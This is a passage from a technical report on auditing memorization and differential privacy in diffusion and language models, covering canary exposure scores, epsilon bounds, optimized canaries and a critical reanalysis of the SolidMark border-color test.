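A diffusion model processes each image many times during training, even one with only two copies in a training set of tens of thousands. Nasr and colleagues mention a CIFAR-10 model from OpenAI that trained for 500,000 steps on 128 images at a time. That is 64 million images, or about 1,280 passes over the dataset, so a model trained for that long would process an image with two copies about 2,560 times. In their other experiments, membership inference was perfect for any example that the model had processed more than 2,000 times.

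If the canary model trained for a similar time, a maximum exposure score after two insertions is unsurprising. It also makes any effect of duplication hard to observe, because further copies cannot raise the score. Shorter training or a much larger pool would better show how memorization grows with the number of copies.

### Comparing the maximum with chance

Matthew Jagielski, who ran the canary experiment, later worked out the exposure to expect when the loss carries no information about membership (*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, 2023). The average is about 1.44, the median is 1, and a quarter of the canaries reach 2 or more.

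The highest exposure among several canaries grows with their number, even if the loss is uninformative. If an auditor plants m canaries and keeps n noise images for comparison, an uninformative loss makes each of the m + n images equally likely to have the lowest loss. The probability that at least one canary has a lower loss than all n comparison images is therefore m / (m + n). With n = 1,024, this is 0.1% for one canary, 1% for ten and 9% for a hundred. The highest exposure would typically be about 4 with ten canaries and about 7 with a hundred.

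A maximum of 7 could therefore be due to chance, but a maximum of 10 is harder to explain that way, especially if several canaries reached it. Even with a hundred canaries, the probability that two of them would outrank the whole pool by chance is below 1%. An exact calculation is impossible without the number of canaries, but the model almost certainly retained information about some of the noise images.

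### Converting exposure into a bound on ε

Jagielski converts exposure into ε using the median canary instead of the maximum. Take the loss of the median canary as a threshold and declare every image with a lower loss a member. Half the canaries fall below the threshold, so the TPR is 0.5. The FPR is the share of unplanted images below it, which is about 2^(−E) if E is the median exposure. The inequality ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) then becomes

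ε ≥ ln 2 · (E − 1)

A median exposure of 1, the value expected by chance, gives a bound of zero. An exposure of 5 gives 2.8, and the maximum of 10 gives 6.2.

These figures are estimates, and Jagielski warns that a valid bound needs a correction for sampling error. With 100 canaries and 1,024 unplanted images, exact 95% intervals for the two rates lower the estimate of 6.2 to about 4.7. This calculation assumes that all the losses are independent. The auditor could avoid that assumption by tossing a coin for each noise image to decide whether to plant it, then applying the one-run theorem of Steinke and colleagues.

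Duplication lowers the bound further. Since k copies of a canary count as k examples, the auditor divides the bound by k. A median exposure of 10 gives ε ≥ 3.1 if each canary was included twice and ε ≥ 0.8 if each was included eight times. Once the canaries reach the maximum exposure, extra copies only lower the bound for a single image.

The maximum exposure cannot be used in this formula. Suppose one canary out of 100 ranks first and the other 99 look like unplanted images. A threshold at that canary's loss gives a TPR of 1% and an FPR of about 0.1%, which suggests an ε of 2.3. But because this estimate is based on a single canary, correcting for sampling error leaves no positive bound. Nasr and colleagues published only maxima, so their result does not establish any particular ε.

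### Low loss and generated images

A low loss on a noise image is strong evidence of memorization, because the model has no other good way to achieve it. In a slightly corrupted photograph, the added Gaussian noise stands out against smooth areas and edges, which a noise image lacks. At step 100, with pixel values between −1 and 1, even an ideal predictor for uniform noise images would leave about 70% of the variance of the added noise unexplained if it had not memorized the picture. A predictor that has memorized the exact picture can subtract it and recover the added noise completely. Noise canaries are also about equally difficult, so the auditor does not have to correct for easy pictures.

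Restoring a lightly corrupted canary is much easier than generating it. To generate the canary from pure noise, the model would have to move toward it in the early denoising steps, and a loss measured at one moderate noise level does not test those steps. Nasr and colleagues do not report searching the generated images for canaries, although a square of static would be easy to spot among pictures of cars and birds.

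A canary can have high exposure in a language model even when the model is unlikely to output it. The number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always choosing the most likely next digit would not have produced the canary. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of 10, which made it about a thousand times more likely than other random phrases. Their extraction algorithms were still far from able to find it. In another model, a sequence of random words reached an exposure of 60, which was also too low for extraction.

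The comparison with the diffusion experiment is imperfect because an exposure of 10 was the highest score the noise canaries could get, but far below the maximum for three random words in Smart Compose. The canaries may have been memorized much more thoroughly than the Smart Compose phrase, but the published score cannot show whether they were.

In *Quantifying Sample Anonymity in Score-Based Generative Models with Adversarial Fingerprinting*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2023) searched a diffusion model's output for an image they had planted in its training data. They drew a gray circle on one medical image, removed the unmarked original, and trained the model on 1,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels. They then generated 10,000 images and applied two classifiers, one to detect the circle and one to recognize the picture underneath. For the first 14,000 training steps, the generated images were poor and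 the model was unlikely to reproduce the planted image. At around 20,000 steps, image quality improved and the model began to reproduce the planted image accurately.

This is direct evidence of copying, but it doesn't give an estimate of ε, because the researchers always included the marked image instead of tossing a coin to decide whether to include it. The small training set also made copying more likely. The canary was an ordinary medical image with one odd feature, so the model could use what it had learned from the other 999 images.

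### Whether noise predicts photographs

Carlini and colleagues chose strange canaries because a random number is useless for a model's task, so any memory of it is unintended, whereas remembering a common phrase may help the model. They recommend canaries far from the rest of the data to estimate memorization near the worst case, and typical ones to estimate the average case.

Some results on diffusion models support this use of outliers. Nasr and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images easiest to identify as members all looked very different from the rest of the dataset. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images they tried, though Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Noise canaries may therefore overstate how easily an auditor can detect an ordinary photograph, but they do not necessarily reveal the worst case. In audits of image classifiers with a proven ε of 10, *Detectability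 without Interference* reports clearly higher bounds for optimized canaries than for random or mislabeled ones.

Strangeness can have the opposite effect when an observer sees only a model's output. The best evidence comes from text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on movie reviews and news articles and used it to write synthetic ones. They put about half of 1,000 canaries into the training data, repeating each several times. They compared an observer who could query the model for its probabilities with one who had only the synthetic text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random canary from the training data scores higher than a random canary left out, with 0.5 meaning guessing.

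| Canaries in the movie reviews, 12 copies each | AUC with access to the model | AUC with synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Unusual machine-written text | 0.999 | 0.620 |

The real reviews had 30 words and the unusual canaries 50, so the rows differ in length as well as strangeness. But the pattern also held when Meeus and colleagues varied only how improbable the text was. As the canaries became stranger, they became easier to detect from the model and harder to detect from the synthetic text, where detection eventually fell close to chance. With standard canaries, an observer who saw only the synthetic text needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to do as well as one with access to the model.

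This is because the model had memorized the strange canaries but rarely used them when prompted for a normal review. The same probably applies to a diffusion model that has memorized static and is prompted for a horse. If so, noise canaries would overstate the leakage of photographs to someone who has the model's weights and understate it to someone who sees only the generated images.

Meeus and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of text. For the movie reviews, a canary that began like a real review and ended strangely gave an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.673 for one that was strange throughout. The normal opening made the model more likely to start generating similar text. A diffusion model refines all parts of an image together, so its canaries have no opening, but an auditor can still combine a natural picture with a random detail. *SolidMark* (2025) does this by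 adding a border with a random value to each training image.

### Noise in latent models

The CIFAR-10 model works directly on pixels, while Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. A separate encoder network first compresses each image, the diffusion model learns only the compressed version, and a decoder turns the generated result back into pixels. For a 512-by-512 picture, the compressed version has one value for every 48 in the original. Photographs survive this compression well because their neighboring pixels are similar, which is not true of static.

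A latent model could probably not reproduce a noise canary even if it memorized the compressed version perfectly, because that version lacks the information needed to recover most of the original pixels. Exposure could still be high, because two noise images may have different compressed versions and the model could assign a low loss to the one it trained on. This is an inference from how the system works, and the available measurements on photographs support it only indirectly.

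*Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) examined how an encoder treats different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Adding moderately fine detail to blurred photographs strengthened the high frequencies in the compressed version. Adding the finest detail weakened them again, so this detail seems to interfere with the encoding of the rest. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) describes the encoder as a kind of denoiser. A membership test that suppresses high frequencies had worked well on pixel models but reduced performance on Stable Diffusion.

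Researchers have rarely used exposure for image generators since then. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, observes that the measure transferred to computer vision, but that most follow-up work focused on language models because canaries are harder to construct in other domains. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses canaries and exposure, but on language models and vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text.

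In *SpectralCanary*, a more recent canary experiment on Stable Diffusion, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) blended a faint trace of a fixed picture of fruit into every image of a collection, fine-tuned the model on those images, and trained a classifier to recognize the trace in generated images. They compared low-, middle- and high-frequency traces with the same number of frequency components and the same total energy. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier's TPR was 17 percentage points higher for the low band than for the high band on a set of Pokémon drawings, and 89 points higher on medical images. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so two-thirds of that energy would fall in the two bands that transferred less well.

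Randomness itself was less of an obstacle. The researchers scrambled the fruit picture so that its shapes disappeared but its mix of frequencies stayed almost the same. The trace was still detectable in the output, even when every training image received a differently scrambled version. The intact picture worked best at a low FPR. Smooth random patterns may therefore suit a latent model better than pixel-by-pixel static. But every image in the fine-tuning collection contained the trace, and a pattern planted in a single image would influence the output far less.

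## Canaries designed to be detected

Auditors can compute canaries that the model under audit will respond to strongly, instead of using noise images, which are easy to make but not fitted to the model. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) did this early on in *Canife* for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. They optimized a canary whose gradient was large and pointed in a different direction from the other devices' updates. In realistic settings, the ε they measured for a round of training was four to five times lower than the proven bound.

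### Differentiating through training

In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues optimize a whole set of 1,000 canary images for a one-run audit. A good canary has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss if it did not. They therefore look for images that minimize

Φ = (sum of the losses on members) − (sum of the losses on non-members)

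Ideally, the canaries would be optimized to maximize the empirical ε directly, but it depends on the number of correct guesses, and a count has no useful gradient.

1. Start with 1,000 ordinary training images.
2. Put a random half of them into the training set and train a small classifier without privacy noise.
3. Compute Φ for the trained classifier.
4. Calculate how Φ would change if each pixel of each canary changed slightly. A canary's pixels influence the weights throughout training, so this calculation has to run backward through all the training steps. The result is called a metagradient.
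5. Adjust the pixels to lower Φ, then return to step 2 with a new random half, new starting weights and a new order of the data.

After 500 rounds, which take 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU, the canaries look like random shapes and patterns. Boglioni and colleagues then used them to audit a larger classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The auditor saw only the final model. The table gives the average bound over five runs, computed with the f-DP audit of Mahloujifar and colleagues. "Fine-tuned" models were first trained without differential privacy on similar public images.

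| Proven ε | Random images, from scratch | Optimized, from scratch | Random images, fine-tuned | Optimized, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Optimization roughly doubled the bound at the two highest values of ε, but the best result is still only a fifth of the proven value. The smallest entries mean little, because the researchers tried many different guess counts and reported the highest bound.

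A much simpler method, suggested by a reviewer, did better on CIFAR-10. It uses a trained classifier to alter images so that their gradients are as long as possible. At a proven ε of 8, these canaries gave estimates of 0.97 for models trained from scratch and 1.79 for fine-tuned models. A canary has the most influence DP-SGD allows when its gradient stays at or above the clipping limit. Pradhan and colleagues got their tightest estimates similarly, using artificial gradients that stayed constant and close to the limit throughout training.

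The long-gradient canaries did not work equally well on every network. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, these canaries gave a bound of 0.21, compared with 1.74 for the metagradient canaries. Both sets came from the same type of small classifier, so success on one architecture is weak evidence about another. Diffusion models differ from classifiers much more than classifiers differ from each other.

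### Keeping canaries from masking one another

The objective Φ does not directly penalize interference, the mixing of canaries' effects that limits one-run audits. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues add such a penalty in *Detectability without Interference*. Their method, IBIS, first estimates how much each training image affects the model's loss on itself and on other images. It then picks canaries one at a time, favoring images with a high ratio of

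(effect on its own loss) / (largest effect on it from a canary already chosen)

In the second stage, IBIS changes the pixels to widen the difference in loss between a model trained with all the canaries and one trained with none. It also adds the penalty

λ · Σ ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩²

over all pairs of canaries, where φ(x) is the network's internal representation of image x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the representations are perpendicular. In linear regression, a suitably defined version of perpendicularity guarantees that adding one canary leaves the loss on the other unchanged. For deep networks it is only a heuristic, but in the experiments the penalty reduced measured interference by about a factor of ten.

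Because the canaries barely affect one another, IBIS can update a single model as the canaries change, rather than retrain the model for every random half. The optimization takes 1.2 hours instead of about 100.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without differential privacy, IBIS canaries had a TPR of 31% at an FPR of 5%. Mislabeled images reached 22%, the metagradient canaries 15%, and random images 5%, which is no better than chance. Part of the advantage over the metagradient canaries may come from fitting IBIS to the cropping and flipping used in training. Without that adjustment, IBIS reached 21%.

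With DP-SGD, the two kinds of optimized canary performed about equally well. At a proven ε of 10, the average bound was 0.98 for IBIS and 0.86 for metagradient canaries, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.30. At a proven ε of 4, the averages were 0.21 for IBIS and 0.38 for metagradient canaries. The main benefit of IBIS for private training is therefore its speed.

Training many models still gives a much more sensitive test. Dagréou and colleagues optimized a single canary with *OptiFluence* (Yaghini, Aerni and colleagues, 2026) and tested it over 1,288 training runs. Across those runs, the TPR was 72% at an FPR of 5%, though the 31% was measured over many canaries in one model. The audit took about 170 hours of computation, compared with 1.3 for IBIS.

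Either method could in principle optimize canaries for a diffusion model by using the diffusion loss instead of the classifier's loss. The auditor would have to average over noise levels and draws of noise to get a usable gradient. Five hundred rounds of training would take a great deal of compute for a large generator, so IBIS looks more practical. But both objectives depend only on a difference in loss, so they would favor images whose membership is easy to detect, whether or not the generator ever reproduces them.

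### Rare tokens and text sampled from the model

Auditors of language models usually rely on simpler designs. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) built canaries by adding a secret of one or two tokens (words or parts of words that the model treats as single units) to an ordinary passage. They compared randomly chosen secrets with the rarest tokens in the dataset, improbable pairs of tokens, and new tokens that appeared nowhere else.

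On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, their best design raised the TPR from 4.2% to 49.6% at an FPR of 1%. They also audited GPT-2 trained with DP-SGD at a proven ε of 4. Averaged over four setups, the audit's lower bound on ε was 0.97 for new tokens, 0.54 for improbable pairs, 0.49 for rare tokens and 0.09 for random ones. New tokens work well because the model stores a separate row of numbers for each token, and no other training text changes that row in the same way. The DP-SGD audits also needed repeated exposure, since the bound was zero with only one expected pass over the canaries.

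Pixels have no equivalent of a rare token, since every brightness level is common. In a text-to-image model, the closest match is a rare word in the caption. However, models such as Stable Diffusion normally keep the text encoder fixed while the image network trains, so a new word would not get its own trainable embedding. Even if the word made membership easy to detect, the model might have memorized a link between the word and the image without learning to reproduce the image in detail.

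Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used the pretrained model to generate canaries. They asked Google's Gemma 3 to write emails that an American energy company might have sent around 2000, then fine-tuned it on Enron's real emails mixed with 3,000 of the invented ones. They held out another 3,000 for comparison. The auditor can read and repeat these canaries freely because they contain nobody's private data.

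The sampling temperature controls how unusual the canaries are. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with its predicted probability, while higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. Mitchell and colleagues tried values from 0.8, which gives ordinary emails, to 3, which gives almost random text. Canaries generated at high temperatures were the easiest to detect by membership inference, but moderate temperatures, from 0.8 to 1.5, were best for reconstruction, in which the model receives the first 50 tokens of a canary and must supply the next ten.

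The best temperature also depended on how many of the model's weights fine-tuning could change. Canaries close to the model's usual output worked best when very few weights could change, and stranger ones worked best when more could. When all the weights could change, even random tokens gave the highest possible score. An auditor who fine-tunes a diffusion model with a small adapter might therefore get weak results from static or abstract patterns because the adapter cannot memorize them. This needs to be tested on images before anyone relies on it.

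A pretrained image generator can supply canaries in the same way. Its samples would look natural, and the auditor could make them stranger with unusual prompts. Because the generator may already have a low loss on its own pictures, the score should be the change in loss during fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues use the equivalent correction for text. A more serious problem for a study of copying is that the model may produce something close to the canary without having trained on it, so the auditor would have to check how closely models trained without the canary can match it.

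Mitchell and colleagues also audited a model's output by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 emails generated by the first and testing which of the original canaries the second model favored. This detected membership much better than counting pairs of words in the generated emails, the method Meeus and colleagues had used. An auditor who can obtain only generated images could try the same approach with a second diffusion model. A positive result would show that the images carry information about the canaries, even if no image is a copy of one.

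### What changes exposure when the number of copies is fixed

Even a well-designed canary's score can vary. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on records with random codes and measured each code's exposure. They held the number of insertions constant and varied the other conditions.

One experiment trained GPT-OSS-20B to classify banking questions, with each canary appearing eight times. The table shows the median exposure for canaries placed in different parts of the training run. The maximum possible exposure with 10,000 candidates is 13.29.

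| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Decaying | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

The model had less time to forget late canaries when the learning rate was constant, but late examples changed the weights very little when the rate decayed. In a vision-language model that saw each canary twice, exposure was higher when the two appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart.

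In the vision-language experiment, adding canaries with 8 or 16 copies raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99. The mutual influence that IBIS is designed to remove can therefore strengthen a signal as well as mask it. One possible reason is that the model learns the general task of recalling a code from the frequent canaries, which then helps it recall the rare ones.

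Whether the training input already contained the code had the largest effect on exposure. The vision-language model received a screenshot and had to type a code. When the code was visible in the training screenshot, median exposure, measured with the code hidden, was only 1.39 after 128 appearances. When the researchers blacked out the code during training, exposure reached its maximum of 14.29 after four appearances. The model could copy a visible code from the screenshot instead of memorizing it.

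These models produce text, but the result suggests how captions could affect an image canary. Suppose the canary is a picture of a sign with a random number on it. If the caption includes the number, training mostly teaches the model to draw the text it is given. If the caption says only "a sign on a wall", the model has to memorize the number to lower its loss on it.

Placement probably matters less for an image generator trained for hundreds of passes over its data, since every canary then appears throughout training. It could matter a lot in a short fine-tuning run, or for a large model trained on most images only a few times.

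### Worst-case or typical canaries

Differential privacy limits the effect of any possible example, so the canary with the largest effect gives the tightest lower bound on ε. This is the formal reason to use worst-case canaries, and Panda and colleagues add a practical one. Developers who plant random canaries have reported little memorization in their language models, while researchers who attack such models have extracted training data. The two groups measure different things, because developers do not choose the canaries most likely to be memorized, whereas successful extraction by definition finds the most extractable data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) likewise criticizes earlier evaluations for failing to measure leakage from the most vulnerable examples.

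An audit that plants typical photographs as canaries can miss memorization in an image generator because it tests only a small sample. If the generator memorizes one training photograph in 10,000, an auditor who plants 500 typical photographs has a 95% chance of planting none that the generator will memorize. The auditor could then report a low ε even if the generator had memorized 10,000 photographs from a training set of 100 million.

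A worst-case canary may have little in common with anyone's photographs. Dagréou and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier for longer and without cropping or flipping. At a false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate was 100% for both IBIS and mislabeled canaries but only 6% for random images. The high rate is evidence that the training procedure leaks, but not that the model reveals much about a typical correctly labeled photograph. Mitchell and colleagues point out that canaries close to the real data may better reassure people that data like theirs is safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results on artificial codes do not measure the risk of extracting natural private records.

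Typical canaries may be more informative for diffusion models than for classifiers, since the membership tests in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* detected most ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a low false positive rate. However, those tests relied on 16 trained models.

The choice of canaries should depend on the audit's purpose. Worst-case canaries are better for checking a claimed ε, because the claim applies to them too and an audit with weak canaries could miss an error in the code. To estimate how much a generator copies, an auditor should use real images of the kind at risk. These should include groups likely to be vulnerable, such as unusual or repeated photographs, with results reported separately for each group. Optimized patterns are a poor substitute because the objective used to produce them doesn't account for generation. If an auditor wants both measurements, separate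 runs are preferable because adding one set of canaries may change the scores of the other.

### Choices for a captioned image

Before training, an auditor of a text-to-image model has to choose at least the image, its caption, the number of copies, the cropping and flipping, the resolution and the latent encoder. The best available tests on such models come from Ho and colleagues, who planted a faint trace in a whole collection of images. They tested whether the collection could be detected, which does not directly measure whether a single image was in the training data.

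The canary image can be a photograph, a picture sampled from the model or an optimized pattern. In the classifier experiments, this choice could change the TPR from chance level to 100%. Those experiments and the language model results suggest that, in text-to-image models, patterns should be easiest to detect from the weights, while natural pictures should be more likely to influence what the model generates.

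A test that relies on a canary's caption can fail if the developer rewrites captions before training. Ho and colleagues compared their method with EnTruth, which plants images with a repeated template and a trigger phrase in the caption. When they replaced all the captions with automatic descriptions before training, EnTruth's accuracy at recognizing models trained on the collection fell from 100% to 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 82% to 50%, no better than guessing, for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their own method does not use captions, and its accuracy stayed at 100% for both models. An auditor should therefore check whether the developer rewrites captions. A unique caption also probably makes a canary easier to retrieve than one shared with thousands of other pictures. Captions for members and non-members need to be chosen in the same way, or the auditor may detect a difference between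 the captions rather than membership.

More copies generally increase memorization, as they did in the language-model experiments. But many developers remove duplicates before training. If deduplication reduces eight copies to one, the auditor will overestimate how often the model trained on the canary. An auditor who wants to measure the risk to a photograph that appears once should plant one copy.

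Cropping and flipping give the model a slightly different picture on each pass. When Ho and colleagues applied image augmentation during training, the accuracy of their test remained at 99.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 100% to 58.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Detection was perfect in the classifier trained without cropping or flipping, but that run also had more epochs, a different learning rate and no weight averaging, so we can't tell how much the lack of cropping and flipping contributed. For a single canary, the auditor should probably compute the diffusion loss over the same kinds of crops and flips that the model saw. A detail near the edge, such as a random border color, is especially vulnerable because a crop can remove it.

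The effects of resolution and the encoder are harder to separate because the two versions of Stable Diffusion that Ho and colleagues tested differ in several ways at once. Shrinking an image before training averages neighboring pixels, which would weaken a canary that relies on fine detail. Enlarging a 32-by-32 pattern would preserve its broad shapes, but the network might respond to them differently. A latent encoder can also discard detail that an auditor optimized in pixel space. The auditor could instead optimize the pixels according to their effect on the compressed image that the encoder produces. That should make the canary easier to detect in a model with the same encoder, but it might not work with another one.

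## Random border colors as planted keys

An auditor can test what a diffusion model has memorized of a training image by inpainting, which means hiding part of the image and having the model fill it in. The team that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen in 2023 tried this on small models trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 randomly chosen images with the left half hidden. They ran the usual denoising procedure, but at every step they overwrote the right half with the true pixels plus the amount of noise for that step, so the model generated only the left half.

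Inpainting gives a different result each time, so the experiment used 5,000 restorations of each image. Each restoration's score was its diffusion loss under the tested model divided by its loss under a second model that had not trained on the image. The ten best-scoring restorations were much closer to the original when the tested model had trained on the image than when it had not.

The comparison with images the model was not trained on is necessary because a model can infer part of the hidden half from the visible half, especially in a simple picture. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues therefore hide a random border color, which cannot be inferred from the visible part.

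1. For each training image, draw a random number k between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This is the planted key.
2. Surround the image with a border of that gray, normally 16 pixels thick, and train or fine-tune the model on the bordered images.
3. After training, supply the picture and its caption, and let the model fill in the border by inpainting.
4. Average the brightness of the generated border. The distance between this average and k is the image's memorization score, and a small distance suggests memorization.

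An image counts as memorized if the distance is at most a tolerance τ. Kriplani and colleagues use 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005, or about 26, 13 and 1 of the 255 brightness levels. (They call it δ, but this report uses τ to avoid confusion with the δ of differential privacy.) They also tried colored borders, with a separate key for each of red, green and blue, but the model usually produced gray ones.

### Why not compare pictures directly?

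Two numbers are easy to compare, but measures of similarity between pictures have known faults. For example, pixel distance favors plain images. Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with a CIFAR-10 model and inspected the ten that most closely matched a training image, using a distance calibrated to how near other training images lie. Most were blurry, nearly single-colored pictures that reproduced no specific feature of the training image they matched.

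The usual alternative is SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies. It turns each image into a list of numbers that changes little when the image is cropped or recompressed, and the dot product of two lists measures how similar the images are. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, treat a similarity above 0.5 as a likely copy of at least part of a training image. They ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, searched about 40% of its training data for matches, and found that about 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5. The search probably missed some copies, but some of the matches were false, particularly for simple textures and drawings. SSCD was trained mostly on photographs, and Kriplani and colleagues recommend it only for similar data.

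Somepalli and colleagues score a model by the 95th percentile of these similarities, the value that only 5% of outputs exceed. A few copies among thousands of new pictures would barely change an average. But the percentile doesn't depend on how high the values above it are, so a model that copies 4% of the time can have the same score as one that never copies.

In *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2024) recommend also reporting the highest similarity and the share of outputs above a threshold. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In one of their tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced outputs with similarity above 0.5 on 45% of attempts. Adding random numbers to the prompts cut that share to 18%, but lowered the 95th percentile only from 0.91 to 0.75. Kriplani and colleagues count hits at several tolerances for the same reason.

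### How many hits come from luck

A model that has memorized nothing will still get some borders right. Suppose its guess is uniform between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the key. The two numbers differ by more than τ with probability (1 − τ)², so the probability of a hit is

1 − (1 − τ)² = 2τ − τ²

This is 19% at a tolerance of 0.1, 9.75% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.005. A model that always outputs a medium gray does slightly better, but no guess independent of the key can be right with probability above 2τ.

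Kriplani and colleagues mention false positives as a limitation of their method, but their tables give raw counts. The table below shows each count with the number expected from uniform guessing in parentheses.

| Model | Images tested | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 16-pixel border | 5,000 | 1,085 (950) | 557 (488) | 68 (50) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 4-pixel border | 5,000 | 1,475 (950) | 762 (488) | 80 (50) |
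| Model trained on CelebA faces | 5,000 | 924 (950) | 466 (488) | 37 (50) |
| Model trained on STL-10 photographs | 10,000 | 1,879 (1,900) | 977 (975) | 81 (100) |

The sample size in the first row must be 5,000, because the appendix gives 5,000 or 10,000 images for tests of a whole model, and this model was fine-tuned on LAION-5K, a set of only 5,000 captioned web images. The caption for the second row gives 10,000, but that model also trained on 5,000 images, and its counts would be far below chance if the sample size were 10,000.

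The first row is somewhat above chance. If the model recalled some keys reliably and guessed the rest, it recalled about 3% of them to within 0.1 and 0.4% to within 0.005. At the strictest tolerance, luck would account for about 50 of the 68 hits, so roughly three-quarters of the images counted as memorized would be false alarms. This undermines the method's main advantage, a score for each image. Repeating the query would not help, because a model that defaults to a gray that happens to match the key will be right every time. Using a different gray on each side might help, if the model could learn four keys per image.

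The CelebA and STL-10 models show no sign of having memorized their keys. A model with no memory of the borders would score about the same on CelebA, but Kriplani and colleagues present the CelebA counts as evidence that the method can measure memorization in models without text prompts. The raw count includes matches that occur by chance, so it is not a lower bound on pixel-level memorization, although a 2024 workshop version of *SolidMark* proposes the measure as an intuitive one.

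The 4-pixel border provides the best evidence for the method. The count at 0.1 would vary by chance by only about 28 either way, and the model had 475 more hits (about 12% of the keys) than even the most favorable guessing would give. The main experiments used the thicker border, which seems to work less well.

### Crops, rotations and blurs

Kriplani and colleagues tested whether the model recognizes the exact picture or only its general content. Before asking for the border, they altered the pictures with four strengths of cropping, four of blurring and five rotations. At a tolerance of 0.005, the count fell from 68 to between 42 and 62. They conclude that the method detects pixel-level memorization.

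Subtracting the hits expected from guessing makes this effect look larger. The 13 altered versions averaged 51 hits, almost exactly what guessing would give, so the alterations removed nearly all of the excess. But the excess was only 18 hits to begin with, and a count near 50 varies by about seven through luck. Stronger alterations did not reduce the count further. The mildest blur gave 42 hits and the strongest gave 62.

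At a tolerance of 0.1, the altered versions averaged 1,045 hits. Turning the pictures upside down gave 1,044, and cropping them to a fifth of their size gave 1,042. A memory of exact pixels seems unlikely to survive these changes. More likely, the model is biased toward certain grays that happened to be slightly more common among the 5,000 keys. Every altered version used the same keys, so this chance imbalance would raise all of their counts.

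### Duplicated images

Each copy of a duplicated image normally gets its own random border, so Kriplani and colleagues checked whether the method still detects the effect of duplication. They planted 50 images at each duplication level, from two to five copies, in LAION-5K and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50 passes over the data. They prompted the model for each border ten times and counted an image as memorized if any output matched any of its keys.

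The share of images counted as memorized rose with the number of copies, but so did the chance of a lucky match. An image with five keys and ten attempts has 50 opportunities for a match. The chance rate also depends on how much the ten answers vary, because an attempt that repeats an earlier answer adds no new chance of a match.

| Copies | Reported, within 0.005 | Chance, ten identical answers | Chance, ten independent answers |
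|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 26% | 3% | 26% |
| 4 | 24% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 36% | 5% | 39% |

The reported figures lie between the two extremes, so luck could explain both their level and their rise. The published table is also inconsistent. With five copies, it gives 72% of images within 0.05 but only 68% within 0.1, although every answer within 0.05 is also within 0.1. The figures may come from separate runs.

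Kriplani and colleagues also trained and released a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 200,000 bordered images, starting the denoising network from scratch. Here all copies of an image had the same border. For the 1,000 images with ten copies each, the model matched 176 keys to within 0.1, compared with 190 expected by chance. For the ten images with 2,000 copies each, it matched four, compared with two expected by chance. The model trained on each sample about 20 times, so if every copy counts as a sample, it trained on each of these ten images about 40,000 times. The only count clearly above chance was for the 100 images with 100 copies each, where the model matched 30 keys compared with 19 expected, but this excess disappeared when the tolerance was tightened to 0.05.

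A model that has trained on a picture 40,000 times presumably remembers something about it, so the border test can probably miss strong memorization. Kriplani and colleagues warn that the test may work poorly with excessive exact duplication, and recommend using a pixel distance alongside it.

### Do changes to the prompt reduce memorization?

*SolidMark* examines four methods of reducing copying, which alter the prompt when the model generates an image by adding noise to the prompt's encoding, replacing or adding random words, repeating a word, or inserting random numbers. Somepalli and colleagues proposed them after finding that a very specific caption can retrieve a particular training image. In their tests, the methods lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity by 4% to 16%. In the border test, the number of keys matched to within 0.005 changed by −4% to +5%. Kriplani and colleagues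 conclude that looser kinds of copying depend more on the prompt, while pixel-level memorization depends on visual cues.

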